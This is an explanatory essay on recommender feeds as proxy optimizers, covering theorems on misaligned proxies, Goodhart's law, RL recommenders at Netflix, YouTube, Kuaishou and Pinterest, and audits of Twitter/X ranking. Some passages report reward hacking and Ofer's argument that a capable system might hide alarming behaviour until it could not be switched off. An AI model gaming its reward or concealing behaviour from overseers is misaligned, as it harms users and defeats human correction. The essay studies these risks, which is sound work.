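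The formulas differ in how much value is finally lost. With logarithms, value is already down to about −4.6 when y is 0.001 and falls without limit as the last worthwhile posts disappear, whereas with square roots it falls no lower than 3.16. Yet both formulas rank all full feeds in the same order, because both rise and fall with the product xy. Users' choices between full feeds therefore can't show which formula is right, so the size of the final loss depends on which one we assume.

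The logarithm is also an extreme assumption. If users judge gambles by their average utility, as economists usually assume, it implies they would refuse any gamble with even a one-in-a-billion chance of a feed with nothing worthwhile in it, however good the other outcomes were. Few people feel that strongly about their feeds. Without diminishing returns, users may lose nothing. If they valued a feed at 2x + y, for example, its value would rise from 12 to 20 as the platform maximized x.

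### The theorem

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result of this kind. It describes the world by L attributes that people value, such as diversity or community well-being. People's true utility, U, rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a cost function, C, also rises with every attribute, and only states s with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible. Both functions are continuous, and each attribute has a minimum value. The proxy rises with J of the attributes (J < L) and does not depend on the rest. The optimizer can take any route that eventually maximizes the proxy.

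If the optimizer converges, every attribute the proxy omits will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the optimizer would not yet have converged.

That might be harmless, so the main theorem concerns when it is ruinous. Pick any level of utility u, however low. Maximizing any proxy of this kind will eventually bring true utility down to u or below if two conditions hold:

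- For every level of utility, the set of affordable states at least that good is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either unaffordable or worse than the chosen level.
- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. How low depends on u.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the compactness condition is also necessary, and that diminishing returns, with some technical conditions, are enough to satisfy it.

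In the ten-unit feed, users' utility falls without limit as y approaches 0 if it is computed with logarithms. With square roots, the utility of a full feed cannot fall below 3.16, because y cannot be negative. The theorem therefore does not apply for any u below 3.16.

The outcome is also fairly mild in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example of a feed. The feed has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only the first two. In the simulation, true utility rises, levels off and then falls below its starting point, whichever two attributes the proxy includes. But the fall is limited. Maximizing the proxy gives about 7.1 of each attribute it includes and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1, compared with a best possible total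 of 20 from 5 of each. Pushing diversity below zero would free no resources, because the square of a negative number is positive.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that compactness rules out every utility function with a lower limit, even though a proxy can surely do harm when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. If the condition holds, maximizing the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than they are now. The ten-unit feed meets it under either formula, because a feed with nothing worthwhile in it is worse than (2, 8). Actual Balance depends only on how people rank the possibilities, so applying it doesn't require choosing between the logarithmic and square-root formulas.

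The condition can fail if the starting point is poor enough. Suppose 8 of the 10 units in a chronological feed go to posts that are neither compelling nor worthwhile, one goes to compelling posts, and one goes to worthwhile posts. If value is the sum of the square roots of the last two amounts, this feed has a value of 2. Even a feed of only compelling posts would be better, with a value of 3.16.

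Adding the missing attribute to the proxy may not be enough either. If the platform scores the ten-unit feed as 2x + y, the highest score is still at (10, 0). *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) proves that a proxy can include everything people value and still lead to the worst efficient outcome if it gets the trade-offs wrong. An outcome is efficient if nothing can improve without something else getting worse. The proof doesn't show that such proxies are likely, but it is a concern for platforms that count surveyed value and give it less weight than engagement.

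### Remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes to the set-up can help. One is to stop the optimizer from affecting anything the proxy omits. If y stays constant, any gain in the proxy can be a true gain. But in the ten-unit feed, this rules out any change, because adding x means removing y. The restriction helps only where there is slack, such as space taken up by posts nobody wants.

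The other remedy is to let people revise the proxy as they go. This doesn't help against a wasteful optimizer, which might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in an included one before anyone could react, so the safest policy would be to switch it off immediately. The analysis therefore assumes an efficient optimizer, which gives up omitted attributes only to get more of the included ones. People then build the proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the extra utility from spending a little more of the resource on an attribute.

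With logarithmic utility, the sensitivities in the ten-unit feed are 1/x and 1/y. They start at 0.5 and 0.125, so the optimizer should maximize x. At (5, 5) they are equal, and it should stop. With more attributes, people would keep switching the proxy to whichever attribute had become the most sensitive. Each step raises utility if the optimizer moves slowly enough for people to keep up. Combining the two remedies, with a proxy that covers the most and least sensitive attributes and holds the rest constant, reaches the best possible state.

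Neth points out that this requires people to measure every attribute and how much it matters, and people who could do that would hardly need a proxy. A less demanding policy is to stop optimizing when people notice that things are getting worse overall. Even that is hard if the damage is slow to appear or has several possible causes.

### Errors at the top of the ranking

Errors in a feed's scores can also cause problems when space is plentiful. Suppose a post's score is its true value plus an error, and the platform shows only posts that score above some threshold. Raising the threshold is a simple model of optimizing harder. Posts that score above a high threshold tend to have high true value, but also large errors in their favour.

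This is one form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the measure's error, meaning how common very large errors are. With a long enough tail, optimizing harder can become useless or even harmful.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the analysis to errors that depend on true value. If both follow bell curves, and true value varies more than the error, raising the bar always raises the average true value of the posts shown. For high bars, that average rises by about (a + c) / (a + b + 2c) per point, where a is the variance of true value, b is the variance of the error and c is the covariance between them. If a is 2, b is 1 and c is 0, each extra point on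 the bar adds about two-thirds of a point of true value. But in an example where enormous errors are fairly common and fall mostly on posts of low value, raising the bar drives the average true value down to its minimum. This would happen in a feed if the posts with the most extraordinary engagement got it by being awful.

A correlation can also break down because the optimizer changes the situation that produced it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give an example from traffic control. Among ordinary drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys, so speed is a sensible proxy. But when the researchers trained simulated self-driving cars to maximize average speed, the correlation broke down and total journey times were longer than under ordinary driving. They found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic policy and blood-sugar control, and in training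 a language model on human feedback. They propose penalizing the system for straying far from a baseline behavior, and they prove that a suitable penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in true value. For a feed, this would mean staying close to a ranking that people already know to be decent.

### Two selves, one user

A platform can also misread its users. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this could happen even at a company that wanted only to make them happy. (The comparison with a bowl of potato chips comes from their paper.)

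One model of user behavior treats each user as two selves. The reflective self has the user's real preferences, decides whether to open the app, and eventually has had enough. The impulsive self reacts only to the post on the screen. If that post hooks it, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop.

After each post, there is a probability q that the reflective self wants more. There is also a probability p that the post hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its moreishness. A post is worth v on average while the reflective self is interested, and nothing afterwards. The time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) posts on average, after which the user is stuck for another p/(1 − p). This gives two formulas:

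average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the average utility would be negative, the user stays away.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1, q is 0.8 and p is 0. The user views five posts and gets a utility of 5. The platform then tests two changes. One makes the posts more deeply interesting, raising q to 8/9, which lengthens sessions to nine posts and raises utility to 9. The other makes the posts harder to put down, raising p to 0.8. Sessions again grow to nine posts, but utility falls to 1. A platform that records only session length can't tell the two changes apart.

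If p rises past 5/6, utility falls below zero and the user quits. Engagement therefore climbs steadily until then and drops to zero, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey".

Moreish posts may also be more enjoyable, like the chips. Suppose v is 2 + 0.8p and all else is unchanged. Utility then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls to zero at a p of about 0.9. Sessions lengthen throughout, from five posts to six and then to almost fourteen. As in the ten-unit feed, the user gains at first, but a platform that maximizes session length will keep raising p until the user gets nothing out of the visit.

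Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the most useful, it must be more moreish (harder to stop consuming), or hold the user's interest for longer while being worth less per item, or both. A long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done is an example of the second case. If nothing is very moreish and everything is worth about the same, maximizing engagement is close to the best a platform can do. To find out whether this is so, a platform can ask users whether they were glad of their long sessions. It can also count visitors, since longer sessions suggest value if the number of users is growing and moreishness if it is shrinking.

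### Do real feeds fit the assumptions?

Unlike the people in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a feed's users can leave by deleting the app. This limits how far the feed can lower their welfare, but not by much. In the two-selves examples where moreishness rises, maximizing engagement leaves users no better off than if they had never used the feed. Leaving also doesn't protect people from the feed's effects on everyone else.

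Users seem to drift away from bad feeds, but slowly. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of academics and staff from seven large platforms. It describes an experiment in which Facebook stopped using some quality measures, including those against clickbait, to rank posts for a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active overall. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.

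Cunningham and colleagues also report good evidence in favour of engagement-ranked feeds. Several platforms have kept random groups of users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years. Those users spent much less time on the platform and were less likely to keep coming back. Opening an app is a more reflective choice than continuing to scroll, so this suggests that ranking did give people something they valued. The evidence isn't conclusive, because habit also brings people back and the rankings included measures of quality as well as engagement.

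A platform can't simply fill the feed with worthwhile posts either, because users can leave. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) describe how one of them rented the nearly four-hour film *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do. Their recommender therefore weighs how enriching an item is against the chance that the user will choose it over the alternatives. It should offer something tempting enough to compete when the alternative is mindless scrolling elsewhere, but perhaps nothing when the alternative is studying for an exam. They think this approach fits YouTube and Netflix better than feeds of short posts, where seeing an item is almost the same as consuming it.

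The theorem also assumes a fixed proxy, whereas platforms often revise theirs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that revision works if people respond before the optimizer has gone too far. But according to Cunningham and colleagues, the A/B tests that decide whether to launch a change typically run for one or two weeks, which is too short to detect a loss as slow as the one in Facebook's experiment. A platform could therefore revise its objective every two weeks and make it worse for users each time.

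The most important assumption is that engagement competes with whatever the objective leaves out. In the ten-unit feed, every post is either compelling or worthwhile, but a real post can be both. If compelling posts were usually worthwhile too, maximizing engagement would also supply plenty of worthwhile posts. But many of the workshop's participants had found that posts with higher predicted engagement tended to be of lower quality, particularly posts about politics or health. This pattern did not hold everywhere. It is also hard to measure from posts that a feed has already selected, which is one reason to audit what feeds amplify.

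Even if engagement and value to users go together for most posts, they may not for the highest-ranked posts, which are the ones a feed shows. In 2020 Facebook analysed surveys that asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. Posts with very high reach, especially those in the top 1 or 2 per cent, got more "bad" answers than average and fewer "good" ones. We would expect this if the largest errors fall on the least valuable posts. But reach also depends on who is posting and how people share, so the ranking may not be the cause.

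## How strong an optimizer is a feed?

In the ten-unit feed, the platform's first changes helped users and only the later ones hurt them, so a weak optimizer might never get far enough to do harm. How far a real feed gets depends on how well its model predicts people, how far into the future its training counts results, what it can do besides ordering posts, and how many people use it. It also depends on the engineers who keep adjusting it and the creators who adapt to it.

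### What ranking adds to unaided choice

In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan attributes feeds' low hit rates (under 1 per cent on most platforms) to people rather than the software. He says people aren't very predictable and don't mind the misses if the app makes skipping easy.

We can't tell much about a feed's strength from its hit rate until we know how often users would find something they like without the ranking. A feed with a hit rate of 1 per cent is a powerful optimizer if users would otherwise like one post in 10,000, but it adds nothing if they would like one in 100 anyway.

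The most detailed published comparison comes from Netflix, which offers films and series rather than posts but personalizes its home page in much the same way. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated how much less people would watch if the recommendations were worse. They did this with a model of what a subscriber does each day, which is to play one title or nothing. Each title's appeal has a part for how well it fits the viewer's tastes (inferred from everything they have watched), a bonus if Netflix recommends it, and a random part. If Vⱼ is the sum of the first two parts for title j, then

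probability of playing j = exp(Vⱼ) / (1 + Σ exp(Vₖ))

where the sum runs over every title and the 1 stands for watching nothing.

They fitted the model to 35 days of viewing in early 2025 by about two million American subscribers, who had some 7,000 titles to choose from. Separating the recommendation bonus from taste was hard because Netflix recommends titles to people who would probably like them anyway. But its system also varies recommendations slightly at random to learn, so the researchers could compare viewers who looked alike in the system's data but happened to see different titles.

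The researchers simulated worse recommenders by replacing the titles in each viewer's recommendation slots, keeping the number of slots the same, and recalculating the chance that the viewer would play anything that day. This measure of engagement fell by 16 per cent with randomly chosen titles, by 12 per cent when everyone got the most popular titles, and by 4 per cent with matrix factorization, which infers tastes from the pattern of who watched what and was Netflix's approach about ten years earlier.

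A made-up example shows why it matters which title Netflix recommends. Suppose recommending a title triples its exp(V), which is roughly the effect a recommendation has on the average viewer's chance of playing it. Without a recommendation, a title that suits the viewer has an exp(V) of 0.05, one that doesn't has 0.005, and the rest of the catalogue adds up to 0.5. If Netflix recommends the suitable title, the total is 0.655 and the chance that the viewer plays something is 0.655 / 1.655, or 39.6 per cent. If it recommends the other one, the chance is 36.1 per cent, about a tenth lower.

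The researchers checked the model against a five-week experiment in which Netflix showed eight groups of about a million users more of some kinds of title and less of others. The predicted shifts in viewing had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts. The simulated losses are less certain than that figure suggests, since nobody ran Netflix on random recommendations. The model doesn't account for viewers learning to distrust bad recommendations, so the losses are probably too low in that respect. The 4 per cent may be too high, since the researchers didn't try to tune the older method.

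Even so, 16 per cent is modest given that *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) attributes about 80 per cent of Netflix viewing to recommendations. Most of that viewing would evidently happen anyway, because people can search, resume a series or settle for something else. Zielnicki and colleagues also examined why people who are recommended a title are so much more likely to play it than the average subscriber who isn't. About 51 per cent of the gap exists because they were already more likely to watch it. Another 42 per cent exists because they respond more strongly than average to the recommendation, and only 7 per cent comes from the effect that recommending the title would have on anyone.

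Ranking probably adds more on a short-video app, where few people arrive with a particular clip in mind. The platforms that kept some users on roughly chronological feeds found that those users spent much less time on the platform.

### Small gains, many people

Once a platform has a good recommender, improvements are small. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, tested a new system called OneRec on two apps with 400 million daily users. Time spent rose by 0.54 per cent on the main app and 1.24 per cent on a lighter version, according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) gives further gains of 0.467 and 0.741 per cent from a later version of OneRec. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes a further variant that raised time spent by 0.37 per cent in a week-long test in Brazil.

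These numbers matter because the audience is so large. If 400 million people each spent an hour a day on an app, a gain of half a per cent would add two million hours of viewing a day. Kuaishou's tests include so many users that it treats even a 0.1 per cent change in time spent as statistically significant.

Narayanan thinks feeds are most powerful, and sometimes dangerous, in the aggregate. A platform can't predict well whether one person will share a post, because sharing is rare and close to random, but its errors average out over many people. After 10,000 viewings, a post that 2 per cent of people share will have about 200 shares and a post that 1 per cent share will have about 100, give or take 10 or 15. The platform can then easily tell the two posts apart, even though it still can't predict who will share them.

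Sharing can magnify a small change in ranking. In a simulated network that Narayanan built, making users 10 per cent less likely to see a post barely changed its reach, but making them 20 per cent less likely cut its reach tenfold. The figures depend on the network, so they can't be applied directly to Facebook or X. But the simulation shows how a ranking can greatly change what circulates while hardly changing what any one person does.

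Scale of this kind makes a feed consequential, but doesn't by itself make it a strong optimizer. A newspaper that reaches 400 million people could also change what a country talks about, without searching for anything. Scale helps a feed's search by providing data and by letting the company keep improvements that a smaller company couldn't distinguish from luck.

### Engineers and creators

Companies also search for a better feed by changing the model itself. For 60 days in early 2025, Netflix tested the effect of such changes on 8.5 million subscribers, keeping some on a frozen version of the recommender while the others got every update. The updates were routine, such as a new model design or different weights on plays and thumbs-up ratings. Aridor and colleagues found that the updates raised viewing hours by 0.37 per cent and the number of days on which people watched something by 0.21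 per cent.

A gain of 0.21 per cent is about a twentieth of the 4 per cent estimated for the whole previous decade. But gains of that size every two months would compound to about 13 per cent in ten years, three times the estimate. Perhaps progress has sped up, or the gains fade as tastes and catalogues change, or the 4 per cent estimate is too low. In any case, the engineers were still finding improvements.

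A ranking model can only choose among posts that exist, but thousands of creators also search for what does well and make posts the model is likely to favor. On TikTok, an account's most viewed video is on average 64 times as popular as its median video, according to a 2022 study that Narayanan cites. A creator who has one such success has a strong incentive to make more videos like it. Narayanan also notes that American politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention.

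This outer search is good at raising whatever the company measures and much worse at producing the effects its engineers intend. Narayanan thinks the engineers have very little control over those effects. When Facebook changed its formula in 2018 to favor friends and family over publishers, posts that provoked outrage also reached more people.

### Credit for the future

X's weighted score is myopic, since it counts only how the user is likely to respond to the post itself. Reinforcement learning offers a way to look further ahead. It trains a system through rewards to choose actions that maximize the total over time:

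r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the reward at the next step, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0, the system is myopic.

In the invented example of a feed that turns a user into a partisan, the system loses one click per 100 posts for a month and gains three per 100 from then on. With a monthly discount factor of γ, the discounted net gain, −1 + 3γ + 3γ² + …, is positive whenever γ is above 1/4. So even a system that discounts the future heavily could gain overall, provided it gets credit for clicks in later months. If credit stops after ten hours, only the loss counts.

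Facebook was using reinforcement learning for notifications by 2018. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes an older system that predicted clicks and "meaningful interactions" and added them up with weights, as a feed does. The new system chose whether to send or drop each notification. For each action it estimated Q, the total future reward, which included activity on Facebook minus a penalty for sending. It sent the notification only if Q(send) exceeded Q(drop) by more than a set threshold. Someone who opens Facebook every morning anyway might be very likely to tap a notification at 8 a.m., but sending it would gain little. Only the new system could take that into account. Activity rose, although Facebook also adjusted the threshold to keep the pattern of sending close to the old one.

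*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, in discussing Horizon, that reinforcement learning adds nothing to an ordinary score if current information about users doesn't help predict their next state.

YouTube applied reinforcement learning to a much larger set of options. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that picked candidates from millions of videos. Training credited each choice with rewards from the next 4 to 10 hours. The model was one of many sources of candidates, which a separate model then ranked.

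The model had to learn mostly from records of what older recommenders had shown. To correct for this bias, the engineers weighted each example by the new model's probability of choosing that video divided by the old system's. A video that the new model would pick 10 per cent of the time and the old system 1 per cent had a weight of 10. They capped the weight at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52 per cent, probably because a few lucky results had too much influence. Their largest reported gain, 0.85 per cent, came from adapting the method to recommend several videos at once.

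Those tests used the same horizon for both groups, so they don't show how much looking further ahead helps. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) tested that directly on YouTube's home page. The existing ranker used a measure of short-term engagement, which the researchers replaced with an estimate of long-term engagement. The model learned this estimate by adding the engagement with a video to its own prediction of long-term engagement from the next page of recommendations. A recommendation could get credit for engagement several days later. In a three-week live test, users spent significantly more time per session than with YouTube's highly tuned short-term version.

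Kuaishou went further by rewarding the return visit itself. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, 2023) describes a system that minimizes the total time between a user's sessions over an unlimited future. Kuaishou launched it fully and reported lasting gains in retention and daily users.

### How far do the new generative recommenders plan?

The generative recommenders that companies introduced in 2025 and 2026 generate codes for existing videos, one after another, much as a chatbot generates words. The first *OneRec* (2025) paper calls the resulting list a "session". *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) explains that OneRec composes the list as a whole, so it can account for how the videos fit together, and then improves its lists using a reward model, a second model that scores them.

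Composing a list of recommendations requires planning over a much shorter period than the next month. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov et al., 2026) argues that OneRec and a similar system, OxygenREC, use reinforcement learning to align their outputs with the reward model rather than to maximize long-term reward. If so, a bigger model would mainly get better at producing lists that the existing ranker scores highly. The OneRec team warned that relying only on a reward model risks reward hacking, in which a system finds outputs that score well but aren't what its makers want.

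Matveev and colleagues built a music recommender that does look ahead. Its discount factor is 0.9 per track, so a reward 44 tracks away, a little over two hours with three-minute songs, counts for less than 1 per cent of an immediate one. Before recommending a track, the system can also simulate the listener's responses to several continuations and pick the most promising, much as a chess program searches through moves. More simulation produced higher predicted rewards, but the researchers tested the system on recorded data and a model of listeners, so those predictions may not hold for real listeners.

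Companies that want users to return next month mostly reward earlier behavior that predicts it. Pyla, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* that returns to Pinterest, where people save and share images, are rare, delayed and only partly due to any earlier recommendation. They therefore looked for behavior within a session that predicts later retention, and rewarded that. Pinterest now uses the method in its home feed, related posts, search and notifications. An earlier Pinterest paper, *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), describes training a recommender on whether people came back to saved posts within a day or a week. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited posts rose by 0.95 to 1.42 per cent.

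So engineers do most of the long-range reasoning in their own analysis, then give the model another short-term proxy. Kuaishou's retention system is the clearest exception. The other systems mostly assign credit over hours or days, and their measured effects on retention are small. For instance, the Brazilian variant of OneRec raised the number of users still active after seven days by 0.19 per cent.

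### Garfinkel and Ofer on a scaled-up feed

A commenter called Ofer guessed that Facebook's feed used reinforcement learning with a reward close to engagement. Ofer asked Garfinkel whether the argument about instrumental convergence would apply to the feed if Facebook scaled up the same method enormously.

Garfinkel imagined a system that orders friends' recent posts and is rewarded for the length of a browsing session. Apart from the social harms he conceded, he expected "nothing too weird" from more training. He reasoned that the system would have no long-run objectives in any meaningful sense, because sessions are short, and that its possible actions are limited. To learn to manipulate the outside world, it would have to explore very strange strategies, most of which would earn very little reward. If it did begin to learn this, he expected people to notice well before it could do something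 like kill everyone to stop their sessions from ending.

Ofer agreed that a short horizon seems safer but said Facebook has good reason to choose a long one. Suppose the feed shows someone a horrible post by a troll. The user argues for hours, decides that Facebook is awful and leaves for months. To use invented numbers, Facebook might gain three hours that night and then lose half an hour a day for 90 days, a total of 45 hours. A system rewarded only for time spent in the current session would learn to show more posts like that one, which Facebook doesn't want.

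The evidence on incentives favors Ofer. Kuaishou rewards return visits, Pinterest rewards signs of future retention, and Facebook's year-long test of notifications showed that a short-term gain can reduce users' activity later. Garfinkel's short-session account is therefore a poor guide to what companies want or where their systems may go, but it better describes what they have mostly built. X's ranker is still myopic, and YouTube's was myopic about engagement as late as 2019.

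A longer horizon also has benefits and risks for users. The feed would learn to avoid the troll, but changing someone's tastes could become worthwhile. We would need separate evidence to know whether systems trained this way actually manipulate people.

Garfinkel's point about actions holds up better. Every page a feed can show just puts existing videos in front of somebody, even though there are about 10⁸⁰ ways to fill a page of ten from 100 million videos. A chess player, by comparison, usually has a few dozen legal moves. Notifications also reach people who aren't using the app, and *HGenPush* (2026) reports that a generative system for choosing them at Kuaishou raised daily users by 0.126 per cent. But sending notifications is still much more limited than spending money or running programs. A feed influences the outside world mainly through the people who watch it and make things for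 it.

Current practice also supports Garfinkel on exploration. Chen and colleagues ruled out trying videos at random because users would get inappropriate recommendations, and instead sampled from videos that the model already rated highly. Learning from old records limits exploration further, because the records contain no results for strategies that nobody has tried. Ofer replied that with enough computing power, training would favor better understanding of the world and better planning, because both help to earn reward. That claim concerns systems far more capable than any of these, and gains of half a per cent in viewing time don't show whether it is true.

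They also disagreed about whether people would notice in time. Ofer argued that a sufficiently intelligent system would avoid alarming behavior for as long as people could switch it off, and didn't think anyone could be confident that it would give itself away before they lost that ability. No feed has shown such foresight, but even a myopic ranker could cause addiction or polarization by accident.

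## Do engagement-ranked feeds show people things they say they do not want?

Even a myopic ranker can serve people badly. In the two-selves model, a feed that maximizes session length fills up with posts that keep the impulsive self scrolling, whatever the reflective self thinks of them. Researchers can check whether real feeds do this by asking people which posts from their own feeds they want.

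### Twitter's picks, rated by the people who got them

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied how well Twitter's ranking gave 806 American users what they said they wanted (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). In an earlier version of the paper, they said they had found almost no previous studies of this question.

A browser extension copied the first ten posts in each user's ranked Twitter feed, covering the page so that the user didn't see them early. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts the user followed. They needed these for comparison because people who follow angry accounts will see angry posts in any order.

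Each user then read both sets of posts, shuffled together, and reported what emotions each post's author was expressing, how the post made the user feel, and whether the user wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. For political posts, the user also reported which way the post leaned, whether its author was hostile to the other side, and whether reading it had changed how the user felt about either side.

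The table gives the difference between Twitter's picks and the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| What users reported | All posts | Political posts only |
|---|---|---|
| The author was expressing anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| The post made them angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| They wanted to see posts like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter's picks were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 SD each. After reading them, users felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08 SD). The researchers had guessed that the ranking would leave people happier and less angry, since platforms test whether their rankings keep users coming back. Users felt a little happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

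These effects are measured in standard deviations (SD) of the answers about posts in the chronological timelines. A change of 0.47 SD in how angry the posts are is much smaller than a change of 0.47 SD in how angry the people are. People also gave their answers just after reading each post, and their reactions may fade within the hour.

The last row of the table supports a narrower complaint than critics of feeds usually make. Across all posts, users liked Twitter's picks slightly better than the newest posts from accounts they already followed. That is a small gain for such a complex system, but it isn't harm. The ranking did worse than no ranking only on politics. Yet Twitter's own tests had found that the ranking increased the time people spent on the platform, which is the proxy here.

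The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users as a whole. Fifty-three per cent were under 35, compared with 33 per cent in a national survey from 2020. A chronological feed also only approximates what people would see if ranking had never existed. People discover many of the accounts they follow through the ranked feed, and the people who run those accounts may have learned to write posts that rank highly. Both effects would make the two sets of posts more alike, so the audit may understate what ranking does over several years.

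### A feed built from the ratings

Milli and colleagues also used the ratings to simulate a different feed. A post scored 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't want it. The simulated feed consisted of each user's ten highest-scoring posts of the roughly twenty available.

The feed ranked by what users said they wanted contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's feed, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing posts by the user's opponents, and nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Users' feelings about the two sides after reading the posts did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

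A small change to how ties are broken removed much of this problem. Ties are common because there are only three possible scores. Suppose a user wants six of the twenty posts, is indifferent to eight and rejects six. The simulated feed shows the six and fills its other four places at random from the eight. Breaking ties in favor of less hostile posts instead sharply reduced hostility to the other side, and the feed no longer tilted further towards the user's own side. Both versions had very few posts to choose from, and engagement ranking had already picked about half of them. Users might have welcomed civil posts by their opponents if more had been available.

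Agan and colleagues, whose work Milli and colleagues discuss, had found the opposite pattern on Facebook for race and religion. Ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own group, and ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. Perhaps people often favor their own race or religion by reflex and disown that bias when they stop to think, but are happy to defend favoring their own party.

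### Values and replies on X

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared feeds with users' broader values rather than their opinions of particular posts. The study covered 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants answered a questionnaire about their values, based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic human values, such as caring, tradition and hedonism. A language model trained on human judgments labelled the values that each post expressed.

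A feed might be full of posts about tradition because the user follows people who write about it. To separate the effect of ranking from the effect of whom users follow, the researchers treated all recent posts from followed accounts as the pool X could choose from. They then estimated how much more or less X promoted posts from that pool into the "For You" feed when the posts expressed each value. If a fifth of the available posts expressed tradition and a fifth of the promoted ones did too, X would not be amplifying tradition.

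Next they compared two orderings of the values, one by importance to the user and one by how strongly X amplified them. They used Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's positions in the two orderings. The result is 1 if the orderings are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Take a user who ranks four values as caring, tolerance, tradition, achievement, and a feed that amplifies them in the order tradition, achievement, caring, tolerance. Every value is two places out, so Σd² is 16 and ρ is 1 − 96/60, or −0.6.

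The values in posts from accounts that users followed had an average correlation of 0.30 with the users' own, for Democrats and Republicans alike. People evidently choose accounts that roughly share their priorities. The values that X amplified had a weak negative correlation with the users' own (−0.15), so X tended slightly to favor values that users cared about less. It most amplified posts about following rules, security in society and tradition, and it demoted posts about caring and dependability.

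| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values X amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values X amplified (replication) | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Posts users liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts users reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts users replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

The replication, whose analysis the researchers had fixed in advance, confirmed the gap between the parties. The correlation for Republicans was close to zero in both studies and changed sign, so the replication did not confirm that X's ranking runs against their values. The safest reading is that X amplified values that Democrats tended not to share and was roughly neutral for Republicans. Both groups believed the feed favored their values more than it did.

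Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but they also replied to things that didn't, presumably to argue. Twitter's 2023 weights favored replies so heavily that an occasional argument could outweigh many likes and reposts. This is the same pattern as in the restaurant-tablets example, but with real users. The partisan gap may also exist partly because the ranking learns from everyone's behavior, and the posts that got the most engagement across the platform were closer to Republicans' values than to Democrats'.

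The evidence on replies is thin. The researchers recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8 per cent of engagement, which implies about 65 replies, divided between two parties. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism needs a causal test.

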